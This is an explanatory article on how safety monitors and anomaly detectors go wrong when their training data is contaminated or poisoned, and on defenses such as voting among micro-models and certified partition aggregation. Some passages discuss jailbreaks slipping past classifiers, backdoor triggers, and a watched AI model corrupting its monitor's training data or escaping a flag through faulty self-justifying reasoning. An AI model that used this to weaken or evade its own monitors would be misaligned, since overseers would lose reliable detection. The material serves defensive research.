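# Training anomaly detectors and safety monitors on poisoned or adversarially shaped data

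## How monitors learn and how their training data goes bad

A monitor is a trained system that flags inputs, outputs or behaviour as dangerous. Companies run monitors on their networks to catch intruders, and plant operators run them on sensor readings. AI developers run them on language models to catch jailbreaks (prompts written to get past the model's safeguards) or misbehaviour by the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage and deception by AI models, defines a monitor for that last use as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model.

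Monitors often learn from records of the same systems where attacks happen. Network traffic may include intrusions, and user conversations may include jailbreaks that nobody noticed. A monitor trained on these records can learn to let through the attacks its operators wanted it to stop. Security researchers have known of this problem for two decades. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

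### Anomaly detectors and safety classifiers

An anomaly detector is a monitor that learns what is normal, usually from unlabeled data, and flags what departs from it. It builds a summary of its training records (such as an average, a list of byte sequences that occur in ordinary traffic, or a neural network that can reconstruct ordinary sensor readings) and scores each new record by how badly it fits. Nobody has to describe the attacks in advance. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) argued that lists of known attack signatures were becoming less effective against attacks that change form with each copy, and that good traffic is a much narrower thing to model than all possible bad traffic. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) makes a similar case for detectors that learn the habits of each user, device or service, arguing that no other method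 can catch an intruder who uses valid credentials and legitimate tools. On their own, though, such detectors alert far too often.

For an anomaly detector, "normal" means whatever the training data contained. Cretu and colleagues worked with 500 hours of traffic from three hosts, about four million packets, which is too many to check by hand.

A safety classifier is a monitor trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples, and it is often itself a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic built them by fine-tuning a small Claude model on synthetic exchanges, following a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other developers collect examples rather than generate them. *DT-Guard* (2026) gathered 1,918,565 raw samples from six safety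 domains, had a language model relabel them, then put the new labels through several rounds of voting and expert checks.

A bad record in a classifier's training data is usually one with the wrong label. The harm is much the same as in an anomaly detector's data, because the monitor learns to accept an attack whether the attack was labelled safe or went unnoticed among normal records.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

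Both kinds of monitor produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real attacks the monitor lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also built a two-stage version, in which a first classifier that needs little compute uses a much looser threshold and passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute but does not by itself cause a refusal. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

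Such small differences matter because attacks are rare. One of the test sets that Cretu and colleagues used held 99 attack packets among roughly 775,000. A monitor that caught every attack but had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would still raise about 775 false alarms on that traffic, nearly eight for each attack. Benchmarks can hide this problem when attacks are far more common in them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists test sets in which attacks or anomalies make up between about 17% and 81% of the cases.

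### How bad records move a threshold

A simple detector might watch a single number, such as the requests a server receives each minute, and flag any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. If it trains on 1,000 normal records with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, its threshold is 100 + 3 × 10 = 130. An attack that produces a value of 160 sets off the alarm.

Now suppose the training data also contains 100 records of that attack, each with the value 160. The mean of the 1,100 records is (1,000 × 100 + 100 × 160) / 1,100, or about 105.5. The standard deviation nearly doubles, to about 19.7, because the attack records lie so far from the rest. The new threshold is 105.5 + 3 × 19.7, or about 165, so the attack at 160 passes.

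The monitor used to catch every instance of this attack and now misses them all, yet the operator may well not notice. If the normal values follow a bell curve, the old threshold flagged about one harmless record in 750 and the new one flags almost none, so the monitor seems to have improved.

Fifty attack records raise the threshold only to about 151, and at least 82 are needed for the attack to get through. But a single record with the value 1,000 raises the threshold to about 191. The damage therefore depends on what the bad records contain as well as how many there are.

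Real detectors differ widely in how they respond to poisoned training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) trained eleven anomaly detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed and added attack records to the normal training data. When the added records amounted to 1% of the original pool, the F1 score of one detector, local outlier factor, fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Local outlier factor compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with the surroundings of its neighbours, so a few attack records in the training data can give later attacks close neighbours and make them look normal. Four other detectors, which summarise the data more coarsely, lost at most 0.068 in their worst condition, although they started from lower scores of about 0.73 to 0.81.

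Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold for each detector on clean labelled data after training, so the bad records had distorted the scores themselves. This is a more fundamental fault than the shifted threshold in the example. The size of the drop may not carry over to other settings, because the study covers only one testbed. For most of the detectors, a random split of the data could also put neighbouring moments of the same attack in both the training and test sets, which probably made the added records unusually effective at hiding the test attacks.

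### Accidents, adversaries and the watched model

Contamination means attacks or anomalies left in the training data by accident, not chosen to defeat the training. In industrial plants, according to Ozbek and colleagues, it can come from missing labels, attack periods recorded with the wrong start and end times, or careless merging of archives. It can also develop over time. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that detectors that keep updating their baseline may become less sensitive to persistent odd behaviour, because the behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

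Wrong labels are the usual accidental fault in training data for safety classifiers, and they are common. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators re-examined prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They agreed with the original label for 72.5% of the prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise the writer's intent, from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts, so harmful prompts are most often mislabeled as safe where a monitor most needs correct labels. For *Protect* (2025), another safety classifier, a second model reviewed the training labels and disagreed with about 21% of them, mostly because the original labels had marked harmless items as violations.

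Some of this reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful rather than plain error. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent mistakes to reference labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. Uncertainty in the labels also makes published miss rates and false alarm rates uncertain.

In poisoning, an adversary chooses training records to change what the monitor learns. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, describes the result as a model that treats attacker behaviour as normal or flags benign patterns. A poisoned record may look identical in the file to one contaminated by accident. But an adversary can pick records with the defence in mind, so a method that copes well with accidental contamination may fail against poisoning. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their detectors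 on data collected during operation, to keep up with slow changes in the plant, and NIST warns that attackers can exploit this retraining. A developer who retrains a safety classifier on jailbreaks collected from users takes a comparable risk.

When a monitor watches an AI model, that model can also be a source of bad data. It writes the transcripts from which the monitor learns, and sometimes the same model, or a closely related one, labels them. The model can corrupt this data without intending to. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a similar failure in a monitor's use rather than its training. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged the company's model Mythos 5 in a security incident, because the model's faulty reasoning presented its actions as justified. If developers labelled such transcripts safe, the next monitor trained on them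 would learn the same mistake.

Researchers have also begun to test for deliberate corruption of training data. *Think Fast* (2026) includes a private set of 36 questions that measures whether models can recognise training examples that would weaken a monitor. Labels that do not depend on the monitored model offer some protection. *Telling FIBS* trained its monitors on statements that are clearly false in context, so there was no need to find out what the model itself believed, and the same dataset could be used for several models.

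### What the adversary is after

An adversary's obvious aim is to make the monitor miss an intrusion or a jailbreak, which the security literature calls an integrity violation. An adversary may also want to cause false alarms, which the literature calls an availability violation. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) explains that enough false alarms from an intrusion detector will lead staff to ignore the alerts, or will disrupt the service because the system blocks so much legitimate traffic.

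A backdoor is a more selective way of causing misses, because the monitor errs only when a chosen feature is present. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes how the model learns a strong association between the feature and a label the attacker has chosen, and later misclassifies inputs that contain the feature. The adversary therefore needs some control over later inputs as well as over the training data.

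Some of these aims are easier for a defender to notice than others. Poisoning that makes a monitor worse overall usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, as NIST observes. A backdoor may leave those figures almost unchanged, because the defender's test records do not contain the feature that triggers it.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model is a statement of what the adversary can and cannot do. Without one, a claim that a defence works against poisoning is hard to interpret. For training data it should answer at least four questions:

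- Which records can the adversary touch, and can it only add records or also change existing ones?
- Does it control the labels too?
- How many records can it reach, or what share of the total?
- Does it know the defence?

Xiong and colleagues rank attackers' access from weak to strong: reading the data, injecting records, modifying them, and corrupting their logic. Control over labels is a separate question because the person who supplies a record often does not label it. For example, attackers can submit files to the platforms where security companies share suspected malware, but antivirus tools or other outside methods assign the labels. NIST calls poisoning without control over the labels "clean-label" and considers this lack of control a realistic assumption.

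A poisoning percentage needs a stated denominator. Ozbek and colleagues measure their budget against the clean pool, so a 10% budget makes the added records about 9.1% of the final training set.

An adaptive adversary knows the defence and chooses the poison accordingly. This matters because a defence that stops weak attacks may not stop an adaptive one. In research on a related problem, where attackers alter inputs to fool a model that is already trained, NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

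Ozbek and colleagues answer all four questions fairly clearly. Their adversary knows the detector's general design and can add attack records as if they were normal or distort existing records, up to the 10% budget, but cannot reach the data used for setting thresholds and testing. These are trusted data, meaning the defender has reason to believe the adversary did not tamper with their source or labels. Ozbek and colleagues concede that this assumption may be optimistic, since whatever corrupted the training records could have corrupted these data too.

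A threat model written for a monitor in operation may not carry over to its training. The threat model for *Skynet* (2026), an anomaly detector for groups of cooperating AI agents, allows the adversary to inject prompts and manipulate documents and tool outputs, but not to falsify the measurements or tamper with the detector. Even accurate measurements contaminate the training data if they record an attack that is treated as normal.

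### Four answers and their assumptions

Defenders have four main methods, each of which depends on an assumption about the bad records. Voting splits the data into small slices, trains a detector called a micro-model on each, and drops the records that too many micro-models classify as abnormal. It assumes, as Cretu and colleagues state, that any one attack reaches only a minority of the slices. Misuse removal takes records that match known attacks out of the data labelled normal or safe before training, and assumes that the attacks in the data resemble attacks already described. Filtering drops or relabels records that a statistical test flags as suspicious, and assumes that harmful records look different from harmless ones. Training that tolerates bad records leaves them in and limits how far they can move the result, as using the median instead of the mean does in the example above. This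 works only while the bad records stay below some number or share. Some of these methods come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the adversary poisons more than a stated number of training records.

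## Voting among detectors trained on separate slices

Voting requires no labels, no list of past attacks and no test for what a bad record looks like. It works with almost any detector because it changes only the training records. The defender can also state the main assumption, how many slices an attack reaches, as a number. If the attack reaches few enough slices, voting removes it from the training data even if nobody has ever described it. A later form of voting uses similar arithmetic to prove that a few poisoned records cannot change a prediction.

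The case for voting rests on attacks being concentrated in short periods. Cretu and colleagues observed that a worm outbreak, for instance, lasts a fairly short time before administrators quarantine or patch the infected machines. A detector trained on 300 hours of traffic at once will treat the outbreak as normal. If the defender cuts the traffic into three-hour slices and trains a separate detector on each, the outbreak affects only the few detectors whose slices contain it, and the others can still recognise it as abnormal. Exceptions include a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server and the fastest phase of a worm's spread, when attack traffic may no longer be rare.

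Ciocarlie (2010), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors*, classes the method as an ensemble method, meaning one that combines the decisions of many classifiers. Bagging, a well-known ensemble method, trains each classifier on records drawn at random from the whole dataset. Random draws would work badly against bursts of attack traffic because they would spread each burst across many slices. If a defender assigned 200 packets from one attack at random to 100 slices, about 87 slices would contain at least one attack packet. Dividing the data by time instead keeps the packets of a burst together.

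### From slices to a clean training set

Cretu and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Cut the first part of the traffic into time slices. In their main test, 300 hours in three-hour slices gave 100 of them.
2. Train a micro-model on each slice.
3. Let every micro-model label every packet in a second stretch of traffic, here the next 100 hours, with 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal.
4. Combine the labels for each packet into a score between 0 and 1.
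5. Drop the packets whose score is above a voting threshold, V, and train the final detector on the rest.

The method uses a second stretch of traffic to save storage. Micro-models are far smaller than raw traffic, so an operator can build them as packets arrive and then discard the packets. An operator with enough storage could instead keep the training packets and have the micro-models label those.

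For N micro-models, where L is the label that each one gives the packet and w is its weight, the score is

score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N).

In simple voting, every micro-model has equal weight, so the score is the share of micro-models that flag the packet as anomalous. In weighted voting, each micro-model's weight is the number of packets in its slice, so one trained on traffic from a busy afternoon counts for more than one trained on traffic from a quiet night. Weighted voting did slightly better in the tests.

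Shorter slices confine an attack to a smaller share of the micro-models, but a micro-model trained on too little traffic will flag ordinary packets as anomalous. Cretu and colleagues found that slices of three to five hours produced usable micro-models.

### How many micro-models can learn the attack

Suppose that a share p of the micro-models has learnt an attack as normal. They label its packets 0. If the other micro-models all recognise the attack as abnormal, they label it 1, and with equal weights the score is 1 − p. The defender drops the packet only if this score is above V:

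1 − p > V, which is the same as p < 1 − V.

So the share of micro-models that learnt the attack as normal must stay below 1 − V.

With 100 micro-models and a threshold of V = 0.35, the vote removes a packet from the training data if at least 36 models flag it as anomalous. An attack that 10 models have learnt as normal scores 0.90 and is removed. If 64 have learnt it, it scores 0.36 and is still removed, but if 65 have, it scores exactly 0.35, which is not above the threshold, and it stays. Voting can therefore work even when most of the models are wrong about an attack. It removes attacks confined to a minority of the slices, but not an attack that persists through all of them.

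The same rule also removes harmless packets. If 36 micro-models flag a rare but legitimate request as anomalous, the final detector never trains on it and may raise a false alarm when the request comes again. A lower V removes more attacks but also more of these requests. At V = 0, one flag is enough to remove a packet, and at V = 1, the rule removes nothing.

The limit of 65 also assumes that every micro-model free of the attack recognises it. If a fifth of them miss it, the score falls to 0.8 × (1 − p), and the attack stays once 57 micro-models have learnt it. Voting cannot make up for a detector that would miss the attack even without poisoning. With weighted voting, p is a share of the total weight, so an attack in a few very busy slices counts for more than one in the same number of quiet slices.

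### The test on network traffic

Cretu and colleagues tried the method on their 500 hours of traffic, which came from hosts called www1, www and lists. They built micro-models from the first 300 hours, cleaned the next 100 hours and tested on the last 100, then swapped the last two blocks and repeated the test. They used two detectors, Anagram and Payl. Anagram looks for short byte sequences that are new to it, and Payl compares the mix of bytes in a packet with the typical mix for packets of that length.

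| Detector and host | Attacks detected without voting | Attacks detected with voting | False alarm rate without voting | False alarm rate with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
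| Payl, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram had missed every attack in the test traffic because the same attacks were in its training traffic. A more sensitive threshold would not have helped, because the detector had already learnt the attacks' byte sequences as normal. Voting raised detection to 100% on all three hosts, while signatures of known attacks caught at most about a fifth of the attack packets.

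Payl gained less. It measures the mix of bytes in a packet, and in some attacks that mix was too close to the site's normal mix for cleaner training data to help. Its false alarm rate on www1 also rose to 6.64%, or more than 50,000 false alarms in 100 hours, which is too many for staff to read. The large improvement on lists came partly from a quirk in how Payl handled 161-byte packets. Without voting, its summary of these packets was poor and caused many of the false alarms. Voting removed the packets from training, so Payl used its summary for a nearby length instead.

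The perfect scores for Anagram come from a small sample. The test traffic held 99 attack packets on www1, 70 on www and 81 on lists, all from attacks on one kind of forum software. Cretu and colleagues name four of these attacks. Any attack that nobody had identified would be missing from these figures. The researchers also chose V, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.45, for the best detection, which an operator without labelled attacks could not do. The width of this range is some reassurance that the result did not depend on one lucky value.

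Two further tests by Cretu and colleagues slightly widened the range of attacks. In the first, they injected four well-known worms, each into a small share of the slices, and both detectors caught all of them after voting. In the second, they put 20 samples of attack code that changes form with each copy into each of the 100 slices, and another 100 samples into the traffic to be cleaned. Every micro-model still flagged all 100 samples in that traffic, because each had learnt only the copies in its own slice. On average, 82% of the byte sequences in a new copy were unfamiliar.

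Anagram's results are also partly due to an additional step after the vote. Cretu and colleagues built a second model from the dropped packets and deleted from the final detector any byte sequence that was also in the second model. If a few attack packets escaped the vote, this step would probably still have removed most of their telltale sequences. Deletion would not be this simple for detectors whose models are not lists of separate features.

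Voting increased Anagram's false alarms modestly. In *Data Sanitization*, an earlier paper with matching results for www1, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues counted 544 false alarms without voting and 776 with it. They acknowledged that the method removes rare but legitimate events along with attacks. Using many micro-models limits this damage. When they repeated the www1 test with a single micro-model, the final detector raised a false alarm on 99.31% of harmless packets, compared with 0.09% when all 100 voted.

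### Choosing the threshold without known attacks

The hand-picked threshold is the most serious weakness in that test. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues replaced it with rules that use only the unlabelled traffic.

The first rule sets the length of each slice. As packets arrive, the system measures the rate at which new byte sequences appear, and it closes the slice when that rate levels off. Slices averaged about 2 hours and 20 minutes on both hosts in the study, www1 and lists.

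A second rule sets V. It ignores packets that no micro-model flags, since these count as normal at any threshold. For each possible V, it calculates the share of the remaining, disputed packets that would stay in the training data, subtracts V from that share, and picks the V that gives the largest difference. This favors a low threshold that still keeps most of the disputed packets, on the assumption that the few above it form a separate, stranger group. If the largest difference is small, the two groups do not separate well, a sign to the operator that the vote may not work on this data.

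The rule set V to 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. With these automatic settings, Anagram detected 92.92% of attacks on www1 with a false alarm rate of 0.16%, and 100% on lists with a false alarm rate of 0.10%. Hand-picking the settings had therefore raised detection by about seven percentage points on www1 and not at all on lists. This partly addresses the concern about the original test, although the traffic and attacks were the same as before.

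Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues also updated the set of voting models as the traffic changed. They used the 25 most recent micro-models, which covered about 75 hours, replacing the oldest whenever a new one was ready. One update took a little over six minutes on a four-core computer. On traffic collected months later, a detector that never updated raised alerts on about 7% of packets, while the updated detector's alert rate returned to below 1%. As with any detector that keeps updating its baseline, a slowly growing attack can pass for a legitimate change in the service.

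### Cleaning image data by consensus

Researchers have since applied voting to detectors that look for faults in photographs of manufactured parts. In *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the training images at random into five subsets and trained a detector on each. Each detector learned to reconstruct the features of normal images and scored an image by its reconstruction error. All five detectors then scored every training image, and Zhang and colleagues trained a final detector on the 40% of images with the lowest average scores.

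They expected the five detectors to agree about normal parts, which look much alike, and to disagree about defects. One detector may learn to reconstruct a scratch in its subset, but the other four have not seen that scratch and give it a high score. The selection uses only the average score and does not measure the disagreement directly.

The tests used Real-IAD, a collection of 150,000 images of 30 kinds of industrial object, with defective images making up 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 50%. As contamination rose, their method scored 93.4%, 91.5%, 89.8% and 87.0%. It beat the eight other methods at 0% and 10% contamination, but at 20% and 40% it lost to SoftPatch, which filters suspicious data in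 another way and scored 90.5% and 89.3%. Their method remained the best of the nine at locating the defect within the image.

These figures do not show how much the vote contributed. The method also outperformed the others on clean data, where there was nothing to remove, so at least part of its advantage came from the underlying detector. The comparison does not include that detector without the split. The number of defective images that remained after cleaning is better evidence for voting. Fewer remained with three, five or seven subsets than with a single detector scoring all the images, and five subsets left the fewest. With seven, each detector had too few normal images to learn from.

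The cleaning also discards useful data, because when 10% of the images are defective, a rule that keeps 40% of the total must drop more than half of the normal ones. Factory parts are so uniform that the final detector can tolerate this loss, but a detector of network intrusions or unusual user behaviour would lose many of the rare legitimate cases that it most needs to learn.

All of the contamination in this study was accidental. The random split relies on defects differing from one another. If the same defect appeared in ten images, it would very likely reach at least four of the five subsets, and most of the detectors would learn it. An adversary who can add several similar records could cause this on purpose.

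### Keeping the voters for the final decision

Cleaning data by vote offers no guarantee about the final detector. That detector trains on every record that survives, and one surviving record may still do great harm, just as a single extreme value can badly distort a simple threshold. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this problem by keeping the voters, each trained on its own part of the data, and having them vote on every new input instead of training a final model.

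Levine and Feizi's method needs labelled examples, so it would suit a safety classifier better than an anomaly detector. It assigns each training record to a part using a hash function, which turns the record into a number. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. The number must depend on that record alone. If it depended on the record's position in the file, an adversary who inserted one record near the top could shift all the later ones into different parts and disturb every voter. Levine and Feizi also sort the records within each part and fix the random seeds, so that training on an unchanged part always produces the same voter.

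Under these rules, adding or removing one record changes one part and affects only the voter trained on it. An adversary who fully controls the record's content and label may make that voter useless, but the other voters are unaffected.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose 80 of 100 voters call a prompt unsafe and 20 call it safe, a margin of 60 votes. Each poisoned record can change at most one vote from "unsafe" to "safe", which reduces the margin by two. After 29 poisoned records, the count is at worst 51 to 49, and the verdict is still "unsafe". A thirtieth can force a tie.

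Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed rule, in favour of the class with the lower number. If the tie goes to "safe", the original verdict withstands 29 poisoned records, and if it goes to "unsafe" it withstands 30. In general the certificate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. A defender who wants to avoid misses can number the classes so that a tie raises the alarm.

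The theorem holds for any training set, so the defender can apply it to data that are already poisoned. If the adversary added no more than 29 records, training without them would have given the same verdict on that prompt, even if the prompt contains a backdoor trigger. The certificate does not show that the verdict is correct, because voters trained on clean data can also be wrong.

Levine and Feizi count an altered record as one removal and one insertion, since the new version may land in a different part. A verdict that withstands 29 added records therefore withstands only 14 altered ones.

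### Reusing records to strengthen the certificate

Deep Partition Aggregation makes the worst-case assumption that every poisoned record moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) showed in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that this assumption is often too pessimistic if several voters share each record.

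Finite Aggregation divides the data into more, smaller parts. If the older method would use 50 parts and 50 voters, Finite Aggregation might use 400 of each and train every voter on a fixed combination of eight parts. Each voter still trains on one fiftieth of the data on average, and each record still reaches one fiftieth of the voters, or eight out of 400.

The gain comes from looking at how those eight voters actually voted. Suppose six chose the winner and two chose the runner-up. A poisoned record that corrupts all eight can switch six votes from the winner to the runner-up, but the other two already went to the runner-up. The margin falls by 12 votes out of 400, where the older calculation would have allowed for 16. Wang and colleagues work this out for every part and, to be safe, assume that the adversary poisons the most damaging parts first. With only one voter per part, this calculation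 gains nothing, because the adversary can pick parts whose single voter chose the winner.

Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of test images that the vote classified correctly and certified against a given number of poisoned records. With 32 voters sharing each record, that percentage rose from 77.12% to 80.17% on handwritten digits with 300 poisoned records, and from 46.44% to 50.31% on photographs of objects with 10 poisoned records. The largest gain was 4.77 percentage points, on traffic signs. With fewer voters sharing each record, the gains were smaller, and in a few settings the result was slightly worse than before. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

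This method takes more computation because the defender has to train more models. The test on objects needed 1,600 models instead of 50, and the test on digits needed 38,400 instead of 1,200. For the objects, the extra models raised the certificate for about 38% of the images, by a little more than one record on average.

Other voting schemes choose each voter's records at random and estimate the result from a sample of voters. Their certificates therefore have a small chance of error, such as 0.1%, which certificates from fixed parts do not have. Wang and colleagues point out that these errors accumulate when a service, such as a monitor, answers an unlimited number of queries.

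### What each voter loses

Every form of voting trains each voter on only a fraction of the data, which makes the voters less accurate. The following results from Levine and Feizi compare the average voter's accuracy with that of the vote. The last column gives the number of added or removed records at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Images and number of voters | Training images per voter | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Records withstood |
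|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Objects, 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Objects, 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, 50 | about 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 100 | about 390 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The vote corrects many individual mistakes. On the digits, 3,000 voters were each wrong about half the time, but their combined vote was right on 93% of the images. Adding voters also raises the upper limit on the certificate, which is half the number of voters. On the harder tasks, however, the extra voters were so weak that their votes scattered and the certificate shrank. A budget of nine records out of 50,000 is less than 0.02% of the data.

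A safety classifier is likely to resemble the harder tasks, and rare attacks add to the difficulty. If a training set held 1,000 examples of one kind of jailbreak and the defender split it into 1,200 parts, about 43% of the parts would contain none. Voters trained on those parts would have to recognise the jailbreak from other examples or miss it. Running the monitor also takes more computation, since every voter must process every input. That may be acceptable for small models, but a developer that screens all its traffic with a language model would have to run 50 of them, or find a way for the voters to share most of their computation.

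Levine and Feizi found such a way that works when the adversary can change labels but not the records themselves. Because the images can then be trusted, all the voters can use what a model learns from the whole set without labels, and only the labels are divided among them. In the test on objects, each of the 1,000 voters was right 75.83% of the time on average, their combined vote was right on 89.02% of the images, and it stayed right on at least half of the images when 392 labels were changed. This would help a developer who trusts the collected prompts but doubts the people or models that labelled them. It gives no protection when the adversary writes the prompts, as users who send jailbreaks do.

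## Removing known misuse before training

Voting fails when an attack persists through most of the slices. Comparing each record with a list of known attacks, which security researchers call misuse detection, avoids this weakness because a match does not depend on how often the attack appears. *Integration of Audit Data Analysis and Mining Techniques into AIDE* (Jajodia, 2006) describes misuse detection as using rules that characterise well-known attacks to detect those attacks and slight variations of them. The rule is often a signature, such as a string of bytes that occurs in the packets of one worm. Misuse detectors generally raise few false alarms, but they cannot detect attacks that their rules do not cover.

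Misuse removal applies such a detector to the training data, and the monitor learns from what is left.

In *ADWICE*, Burbeck and Nadjm-Tehrani recommend removing known misuse from the training data of anomaly detectors on live networks, to save some of the work of cleaning by hand. They expect existing misuse detectors with up-to-date rules to find many of the currently known attacks. The operator must then decide how much more effort to put into cleaning. They did not test this step in their own experiments, because they could generate normal traffic on a test network.

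### Advantages over voting

Removing known misuse takes little extra work, whereas voting requires dozens of extra models. Most commercial intrusion detection systems already rely mainly on signatures, so an operator often has the matcher and needs only to run it once over the training data.

Staff can also check the deletions, because each one traces back to a rule they can read, whereas a vote produces only a score. If a faulty rule has removed harmless traffic, they can restore it.

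Finally, the method does not assume that attacks are rare, because a signature matches the packets in a flood regardless of how many there are. Burbeck and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that scans and floods of requests can produce large amounts of attack data, while some legitimate activities produce very little. A detector that treats only large groups of similar records as normal will accept these attacks and flag the legitimate activities.

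The harm from an attack left in the training data depends on the detector. Burbeck and Nadjm-Tehrani's detector, ADWICE, groups similar records into clusters and flags a new record if it lies too far from the centre of the nearest cluster, regardless of how many records that cluster contains. A single attack record unlike anything else in the training data can therefore form its own cluster, and the detector will then miss later attacks that resemble it.

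ADAM, the system in Jajodia's report, instead builds a profile of normal behaviour from frequent associations in connection records, such as many connections from one address to another. A few leftover attack connections would be too rare to enter the profile, but a scan that made thousands of connections could enter it, and ADAM ignores any association already there. For a detector like ADAM, misuse removal is therefore most useful against high-volume attacks, which voting handles worst.

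ADAM is also an example of removal with perfect knowledge of the attacks, because its training data came with labels. The first stage of training could therefore delete every attack connection before building the profile. The second stage went through the whole dataset, attacks included, and trained a classifier on the associations missing from the profile. Jajodia reports good results for two types of attack on test data from DARPA, the US defence research agency. But Cretu and colleagues describe the 1999 edition of those data as flawed, and mention a growing consensus that researchers should ignore new results based on it.

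Operators of real networks rarely have such labels. In *Bootstrapping a Data Mining Intrusion Detection System*, Barbará, Li and colleagues (2003) addressed how to get such a system started. In *MORPHEUS*, Tandon, Mitra and Chan (2004) set out to refine unlabelled records into a clean dataset for training an anomaly detector.

### Signatures and voting on the same traffic

Cretu and colleagues compared voting with signatures from Snort, a widely used misuse detector. They gave the signatures to Anagram, the detector that looks for unfamiliar byte sequences, and tested it on the same three hosts.

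| Host | Attack packets in the test | Detected with signatures | Detected with voting | False alarm rate with signatures | False alarm rate with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 99 | 20.20% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| www | 70 | 17.14% | 100% | 0.29% | 0.34% |
| lists | 81 | 18.51% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Anagram detected no attack packets when trained on the uncleaned data. When signatures were used to clean the data, it detected the equivalent of 20, 12 and 15 attack packets on the three hosts, but still missed about four in five.

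Signatures caused fewer false alarms than voting. On www1, signatures caused about 310 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 775 for voting. On www the advantage was small, because cleaning with signatures raised the false alarm rate to 0.29%, from 0.01% without any cleaning. Cretu and colleagues also divided the detection rate by the false alarm rate, and on this measure voting did two to five times better than signatures.

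However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing known misuse. Cretu and colleagues put the Snort signatures into what they call an "abnormal model". Ciocarlie explains that Anagram can store byte sequences from both malicious and normal traffic, and scores a packet by the balance between them. The signatures may therefore have helped Anagram recognise attacks during the test without removing any packets from its training data. Deleting every training packet that matched a signature would also have removed the packet's other byte sequences, including those that no signature covers. That might have improved detection of the attacks known to Snort, but it would have done little to improve detection of others.

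The result suggests that the signatures covered few of these attacks. But these attacks all targeted one kind of forum software, so an operator whose traffic contained more familiar worms might have seen a much higher figure.

### What a list of known attacks leaves behind

A signature exists only after someone has found an attack, analysed it and written a rule. Until then the attack stays in the training data. Cretu and colleagues note that a detector that relies on Snort will also miss old threats for which Snort has no rule.

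A filter may miss even a known attack if the attack's code changes with each copy. Ciocarlie cites a study by Crandall and colleagues, who found that a single continuous string of bytes is not an effective signature for filtering content. Signatures made of several shorter strings worked only when the attack exploited a rarely used part of a protocol. If the attack uses a common part, the strings that stay the same in every copy are also likely to occur in legitimate traffic.

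An operator who keeps the raw training records can close part of this gap later by scanning them again whenever new rules arrive, deleting the new matches and retraining. This takes storage, and it works only if somebody eventually discovers the attack. If another site discovers it first, sharing models of abnormal traffic can help.

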